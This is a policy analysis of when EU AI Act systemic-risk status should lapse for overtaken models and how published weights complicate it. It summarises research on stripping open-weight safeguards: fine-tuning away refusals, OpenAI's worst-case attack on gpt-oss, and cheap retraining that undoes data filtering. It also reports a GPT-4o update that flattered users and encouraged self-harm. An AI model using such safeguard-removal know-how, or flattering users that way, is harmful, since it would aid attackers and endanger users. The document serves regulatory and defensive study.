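Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on July 23, 2024. Epoch estimates its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU threshold. Because the model was on the market before August 2025, Meta has until August 2, 2027 to meet the Act's obligations for it.

According to Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B*, a page of the model's test results, it ranked second of 67 tracked models when it came out and now ranks 169th of 248. Its score on the index is about 129, one point behind the best model of July 2024. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174. Llama is therefore about 45 points behind. (Epoch recalculates all the scores together when new results come in, so they can shift by a point or so.)

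Llama is about two and a half years behind the frontier, since the best models were last at its level around June 2024. Dividing the 45-point gap by the frontier's rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, as reported by Epoch AI, would give a misleading lag of more than three years. The first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, caused a jump that September, and Fable 5.2 is above the trend.

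Epoch AI intends equal distances on its scale to represent equally impressive improvements. On that scale, Llama is about as far below Fable 5.2 as it is above Cerebras-GPT-13B, a weak model from March 2023.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Llama 3.1 405B | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 85% | 88% |
| GPQA Diamond | Hard science questions | 51% | 97% |
| MATH Level 5 | Difficult mathematics | 50% | 98% |
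| WeirdML | Unusual machine-learning tasks | 21% | 94% |
| Cybench | Hacking exercises | 8% | 93% |

Llama is far behind the best models on the hacking exercises, even though its score on MMLU, an old and saturated benchmark, makes it look nearly up to date.

Much smaller models have also overtaken Llama. Google's Gemma 4 31B, released in April 2026, scores 142, 13 points more than Llama, with 31 billion parameters to Llama's 405 billion. By the Commission's formula for estimating compute, Google would have had to train a model of that size on about 54 trillion tokens to reach the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the number implied by Llama's compute. Gemma 4 31B is therefore probably below the threshold, so only the weaker model would be presumed under the Act to have high-impact capabilities. Epoch AI warns that developers of downloadable models may tune them more aggressively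 to benchmarks, but both of these models are downloadable, so that could hardly explain the whole gap.

The European Commission asked providers to notify it in August 2025 of models they were planning or training for later release, but it gave no such date for models already on the market. If Meta has not yet notified the Commission about Llama, it can arguably wait until 2027, and the Commission would then compare Llama with the best models of that year. If the frontier keeps rising by 14 points a year, Llama will be about 55 points behind by then, and Meta might have an easy rebuttal. Heron's provider had to notify in 2026, so Heron does not get this later comparison.

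### Reasons to let the status lapse

The simplest reason to end the designation of overtaken models is that the Commission has few people to monitor them. In July, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people. If the unit stayed that size and Kumar and Manning's estimates of the number of models were right, each person would have between three and nine models above 10^25 FLOP to monitor by the end of 2028.

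Attackers also have reason to prefer better models. Someone who wants help breaking into a network gains little from Llama if a stronger model is available on similar terms. The duties would therefore prevent less harm, because a person who can't get help from one model can turn to another.

The fact that equally dangerous models are available can justify ending a model's designation only if those alternatives will remain available whatever the regulator does. Otherwise, a regulator reviewing ten such models one at a time could end the designation of all ten, each time because the other nine are available.

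Defenses improve too. In a 2025 essay, Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, used the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a leading model first gaining a dangerous ability and that ability becoming cheap and widespread. She argued that governments cannot stop such abilities from spreading for long, so they should use the delay to prepare. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown had similarly argued in 2023 that more efficient training lets more developers reach any given level of capability, but that those with the most compute usually reach it first, which gives everyone else some warning.

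Epoch's scores give a rough idea of how long a buffer lasts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 130 in June 2024, and Gemma 3 27B, a much smaller model that anyone can download, reached 131 nine months later. OpenAI's o1 reached 143 in December 2024, and Gemma 4 31B came within a point of it nearly 16 months later. These examples suggest that defenders should plan on having about a year, although two are too few to establish a rule and a general score may not track a particular dangerous ability.

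In some fields, defenders can achieve a lot in a year. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself, and it let partner organizations use the model to fix bugs before the public release. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organizations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities that June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Disclosing a flaw does not repair every computer that has it, but an attacker who gets the same ability in 2027 should find fewer easy targets. Biological defenses take much longer. A new vaccine or a network for detecting outbreaks can need years of work, so a buffer long enough to prepare for cyberattacks could be far too short to prepare for a pandemic.

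### Why an old model can still be dangerous

If Heron can explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, it can still do so after better models appear. Newer models may make an old one more useful to an attacker, for example by writing better software for it to use.

Llama is a poor basis for a general rule because it was never very capable at the most worrying tasks. It solves 8% of the Cybench exercises today and presumably could not have done much better in 2024. The best models now solve 93%, and they will still be able to do so when newer models have far surpassed them. Letting Llama's status lapse seems to carry almost no risk, but a rule based on Llama would later apply to models that can find serious security flaws without help.

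Attackers sometimes choose a less capable model, because the newest hosted models often have the strongest filters and their providers watch for misuse. If an older hosted model lost its status, regulators would stop watching it and its provider would have less reason to maintain its safeguards, so attackers could find it more attractive.

Old models can also stay popular. A company that has built and tested a product on one model has to repeat much of that work to switch, and ordinary users can be attached to a model for reasons unrelated to its abilities. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users complained that it restored the model for paying customers within days. GPT-4o scores about the same as Llama on Epoch's index. Wide use carries its own risk of manipulation, which a model's ranking doesn't measure.

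On balance, being overtaken by newer models is a good reason to review a model's status, but not to end it automatically. The case for letting the status lapse is strongest when the model is far behind, was never strong in a dangerous field and has few users left.

### Possible rules for lapse

The Commission could choose among several kinds of rule. The numbers in the table are illustrative, and 28 points is two years of progress at the recent rate.

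| Rule | When Llama would have qualified for release | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term of two years after release | July 23, 2026 | Takes no account of what the model can do |
| At least 28 points behind the best model | March 5, 2026 | Releases models sooner when progress speeds up |
| Absolute safety test | Whenever it passed | Expensive, and some models might never pass |
| Two years and 28 points, then a short safety check | July 23, 2026, if it passed | More complicated |

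A fixed term would be easy to administer, and every provider would know on the day of release when its duties were due to end. But a model released in 2026 and substantially upgraded in 2028 would still count as the same model. Unless each major upgrade restarted the term, the model could lose its status just after it became more dangerous.

Ending a model's status once it falls a set distance behind the frontier fits the Act's definition best, but nobody can measure that distance precisely. Epoch AI gives Llama's score a 90% interval of about 125 to 131. Even if every other score were exact, Llama would have qualified to lose its status in November 2025 with a score at the bottom of that range, but not until April 2026 with a score at the top. A model with a low overall score but a dangerous specialty, such as virology, could also qualify too early.

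The bigger problem, shown in the table, is that faster progress would make models lose their status sooner, just when defenders had less time to adapt to each new ability. At 14 points a year, a 28-point gap between a model and newer ones takes two years to open. If progress doubled in speed, it would take one. A minimum term would prevent this earlier loss of status.

An absolute test would check whether the model can still help someone cause serious harm, which is what matters most. With the model's safeguards removed, the Commission would test it against a set level in each risk area, and could relax a level as defenses improved. A model that could once have exploited a common flaw might pass after nearly everyone had fixed it. But testing would be slow and never quite conclusive. An absolute test would also fit badly with the Act, which compares models with one another.

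The mixture seems best because it uses the cheap measures to decide which models deserve an expensive look. It could work like this:

1. Once a model has been on the market for two years and is at least 28 points behind, the Commission opens a review without waiting for a request.
2. Within three months, it runs short tests in the main risk areas, with the safeguards removed, and asks the provider how many people still use the model.
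3. The status ends unless the Commission gives a specific reason to keep it.
4. The provider continues to report serious incidents, and it notifies the Commission before any major upgrade.

Llama would probably lose its status under this procedure. Its general scores and Cybench result are low, though the Commission would still need to check its knowledge of biology. The copies that people have already downloaded raise a separate problem. A model at Fable 5.2's level would come up for review around November 2028 if the frontier kept advancing at its recent pace. It might well keep its status, because it could be two years out of date and still able to do serious damage.

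The Commission could introduce part of this now by using a delegated act to raise the compute threshold or add a capability benchmark. Lawmakers would probably have to amend the Act to set deadlines for reviewing individual models and lighter duties for models that lose their status. Until then, the Commission could decide each year whether to change the threshold and publish its reasons, even when it leaves the threshold unchanged. That would at least keep the presumption from covering more and more models it wasn't written for.

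## Why releasing a model's weights complicates ending its designation

There is a good case for ending Llama 3.1 405B's systemic-risk status because it has fallen far behind newer models. But Meta has published its weights, the trained parameters needed to run it, so people who have downloaded them can keep using the model whatever Meta or the European Commission decides. This makes most of the duties that come with the status less effective, and it makes some mistakes about the status impossible to undo.

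### What the provider gives up

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. People were downloading it more than three million times a month from the sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI could stop offering the model but could not change or delete the existing copies.

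Users can also remove a model's safeguards, by switching off filters that run alongside it and training away its refusals. Casper and colleagues note that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. An attacker doesn't need the skill to do this personally. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese open-model developer Z.AI (2026), points out that one expert team can strip the safeguards and republish the model for everyone else. The largest models still need expensive hardware, which keeps some people from misusing them.

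Once a provider publishes a model's weights, it can no longer withdraw the model, whereas GE Capital could sell a business and the provider of a hosted model can shut it down. Suppose the provider of Kestrel, the hypothetical model that the Commission designated by decision, publishes the model's weights and later removes the software tools from its own service. Removing the tools would be a poor reason to end the designation, because users could connect similar tools themselves.

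A mistake by the Commission usually does more harm before a model's weights are released than after. If the Commission wrongly accepts a rebuttal before release, the provider may publish a dangerous model without the required safety work, and restoring the status later cannot get the copies back. If it wrongly ends the status after release, the copies are already public, so the loss is limited to whatever the duties would have achieved in the meantime, which might include a timely warning.

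### The Article 55 duties after release

If the duties last as long as anyone uses the model, the provider of a popular open-weight model could owe them for decades.

Evaluation is most valuable before release, while the provider can still decide not to publish the weights. Later tests are still useful because attackers' methods improve, but outsiders can run them too, and the AI Office can download the model without asking for access. The provider's main advantage in testing is that it knows how it trained the model.

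**Assessing and mitigating risks** depends largely on persuading others once the weights are public. A provider can update a hosted model for every user at once, but users of an open-weight model have to choose to install a safer version. The provider can still publish a filter or ask sharing sites to remove dangerous variants. Warnings may be the most useful remaining measure. For example, if testers discover that a public model can exploit a flaw in common software, the provider can tell the software's maker before attackers notice.

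**Incident reporting** is harder because the provider no longer sees how people use the model. It can still hear from victims and researchers, watch for modified versions on sharing sites, and look for patterns of abuse on its own hosted service. Passing on what it learns takes little effort, and the AI Office can compare reports from several providers. But hearing of no incidents is only weak evidence that none occurred.

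The **cybersecurity** duty is the least useful one for public weights, since anyone can download them. It still makes sense for unreleased versions, such as the deliberately dangerous ones that OpenAI made for testing before it released gpt-oss and kept private. A recital quoted in the European Commission's guidelines calls for protection along the entire lifecycle only "if appropriate", so the Commission could stop requiring it for the public weights.

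### The open-source exemptions

Ending a model's systemic-risk status can restore three exemptions for its provider if the model is free and open-source. According to the European Commission's FAQ, the provider would then not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, supply documentation to companies that build on the model, or appoint an EU representative if it is based outside the EU. It would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

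A provider that publishes a model's weights qualifies for the open-source exemptions only if the licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without payment, and the provider also publishes information about the model's architecture and use. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it allows only research use or requires extra permission above a certain number of users. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires separate permission for companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so Meta would probably not regain the exemptions. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, which fits the conditions much better.

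The documentation exemptions matter less for an old model, because the provider has already written most of the documents. Losing the representative could be more serious, because the Commission might then have no contact in the EU for a foreign developer whose model European companies still run.

### When a modifier becomes responsible

Someone who modifies an open-weight model can legally become its provider. The European Commission thinks this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For Heron, the hypothetical model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, that threshold is about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate a systemic-risk model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP. A modifier who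 exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties for the modified version.

This test covers large modifications, but removing a safeguard usually takes only a small one. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) attacked their own models by retraining them on up to 305 million tokens. The original training had used 550 billion, so the largest attack took about 0.06% of the original compute. The Commission's threshold of a third is about 600 times higher. Because that threshold is only indicative, the Commission could still decide that a small modification had significantly changed the risk, but someone planning an attack is unlikely to file a notification.

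For most modified versions, the original provider is therefore the only company with systemic-risk duties, although it does not control those versions. If the Commission ended the original model's systemic-risk status, the presumption that a large modification also has high-impact capabilities would no longer apply, but the modified version could still qualify as a systemic-risk model in another way.

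### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before publishing a model, a provider can imitate an attacker. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at OpenAI did this before the company released gpt-oss. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

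The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero. They then tried to make one version as good as possible at biology, with access to a web browser, and another as good as possible at hacking, using 264 practice challenges. They compared the results with three open-weight models from Chinese developers and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which it considers a model to significantly increase existing routes to severe harm.

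| Test | Result for the attacked versions of gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point better than o3 on one, worse on the rest |
| Biology tests by SecureBio, an outside group | About equal to o3, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
| Hacking challenges | Below o3 |
| Attacks on simulated networks | 0% without hints, as for every model tested |

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's safety advisers reviewed this work and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field. The study itself found that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open-weight models.

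This kind of test suits a rebuttal under the AI Act, because the Commission disregards safeguards and the researchers removed them. But the result would have made a poor rebuttal. The criterion under the Act is whether a model matches the most advanced ones, and o3 was among those in August 2025. A biology score close to o3's would have supported systemic-risk status, even though it also supported OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

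The researchers also did not give the rival models the same extra training, so gpt-oss may have added less to the existing risk than the comparison suggests. But their training sets were small and their tools simple, so a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model. Attackers will also have better methods in 2027, which they can use on the same weights.

### Whether filtered training data is enough

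The other main kind of evidence comes from keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, and their strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training run. The filtered models scored no better than chance on one format of a test of biological-threat knowledge, and about as well as unfiltered models on unrelated subjects. They resisted retraining for 10,000 steps, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred.

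O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 training steps is not many, and that anyone able to run a hundred could probably run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to get, since the dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make. None of their defenses withstood retraining combined with supplying the missing information in the prompt.

Filtering also has to be thorough. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect when they compared the model with a similar one trained without that reduction.

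In late 2026, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues reported mixed results in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They left viral proteins out of the training data for models that analyze protein sequences. The filtering worked better in larger models and barely affected performance on other proteins. But retraining on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for about $80 of computing time, even in the largest model. They estimate that someone who already had suitable data could undo the Deep Ignorance filtering for less than $100.

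Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, retested the Deep Ignorance models. They first made a mathematical change to the filtered model's weights that took little computation and did not alter its answers. After brief retraining, the altered model got 69.3% of the training questions right, against 68.9% for the unfiltered model and 58.5% for the filtered model without the change. They conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance. That is a strong conclusion to draw from three short runs per model, especially since the filtered model still scored lower on questions outside the training set, 54% against 60%. But the result shows that a safeguard can look durable because the testers missed an easy attack.

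In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical knowledge and also actively suppressed it during the main training run. Restoring the knowledge in a one-billion-parameter model then took more than 20 times as much text as after filtering alone. Nobody has shown that this works in a model the size of Heron.

A provider should therefore not offer filtering as proof that its model will always lack the filtered knowledge. It should report how much data, expertise and computing the best known attack requires, and expect those requirements to fall. Eighty dollars will not stop a serious attacker, so the difficulty of finding the data and using it well matters more in the estimate.

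### Permanent risk or added risk

One side of the debate stresses that nobody can undo a release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that open-weight models have "no undo button", but objects to treating them all alike, since some popular ones are about 400 times larger than others. Concordia AI and Z.AI argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. They recommend releasing borderline models in stages. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3, letting vetted security partners test it first, then offering hosted access and publishing the weights last. The same reasoning can support a lasting designation, because copies of the model remain and attackers keep learning how to get more out of them.

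The other side asks what a model adds to dangers that already exist. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call this "marginal risk" and set out six steps for assessing it:

1. Identify the threat and who would carry it out.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Establish which defenses already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
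5. Consider how easily society could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" found that six of seven earlier studies had not fully analyzed how much risk open models add. In its own examples, open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws but considerable risk in fake sexual images of real people. The finding about software flaws depended on defenders keeping better tools than attackers. It dates from early 2024, when models were much worse at finding flaws, so the analysis would need repeating today.

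On this view, duties on an old model with public weights protect nobody if an attacker can download another model that is equally capable. Published weights also stay available whatever the regulator does, while a hosted alternative may be taken offline.

Wallace and colleagues, who used marginal risk to support the release of gpt-oss, also give the best argument against relying on it alone. A series of releases can add up to a dangerous level of risk even if no single release adds much. If each of ten models is 4% more dangerous than the last, the tenth is 48% more dangerous than the model available before the series began, yet a regulator that ignored increases below 5% would have objected to none of them. They therefore want developers to consider absolute risk as well. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot cover unknown dangers and is not a complete basis for deciding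 whether to release a model.

Both sides have a point, but about different decisions. Before release, the provider can still keep the weights private, so a strict test can prevent a great deal of harm. After release, the Commission can decide only whether the provider keeps its duties, so the question is how much harm keeping them would prevent.

### Keeping a few duties

Applying the rule for weighing duties against their cost shows how much this matters. Suppose again that a dangerous Heron would cause an expected €2 billion of harm a year. The other inputs are also illustrative, since nobody has measured how much harm the duties prevent.

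| Situation | Share of harm prevented | Yearly cost | Duties worthwhile if the chance that Heron is dangerous exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full duties, weights private | 25% | €10 million | 2% |
| Full duties, weights public | 1% | €10 million | 50% |
| Light duties, weights public | 0.5% | €0.5 million | 5% |

A middle course would end the active duties, such as regular evaluations and protecting the public weights. The provider would still report serious incidents and notify the Commission of major upgrades, as suggested for overtaken models. It would also notify the Commission of other substantial changes, such as a new attack that made a dangerous ability much easier to bring out. A foreign provider would keep its EU representative.

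The Commission could ask a provider seeking reassessment to promise such notifications, as it does after accepting a rebuttal. But imposing light duties on the provider of every model that loses the status would probably require a change in the law.

Designating a public model again could not bring back the copies, but it could lead to warnings and prompt sharing sites to remove the model, which would make casual misuse harder. Concordia AI and Z.AI likewise expect the response to shift to the wider ecosystem when a model turns out to be unacceptable after release. These measures are a weak remedy for a model that could help cause a catastrophe, so such a model should keep its full status even if the remaining duties prevent only a little harm.

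The middle course could also tempt providers to publish weights to escape duties sooner. To prevent that, the Commission should not accept publication itself as a reason to end a model's designation, and it could keep the full duties in place for a minimum period after release, perhaps two years.
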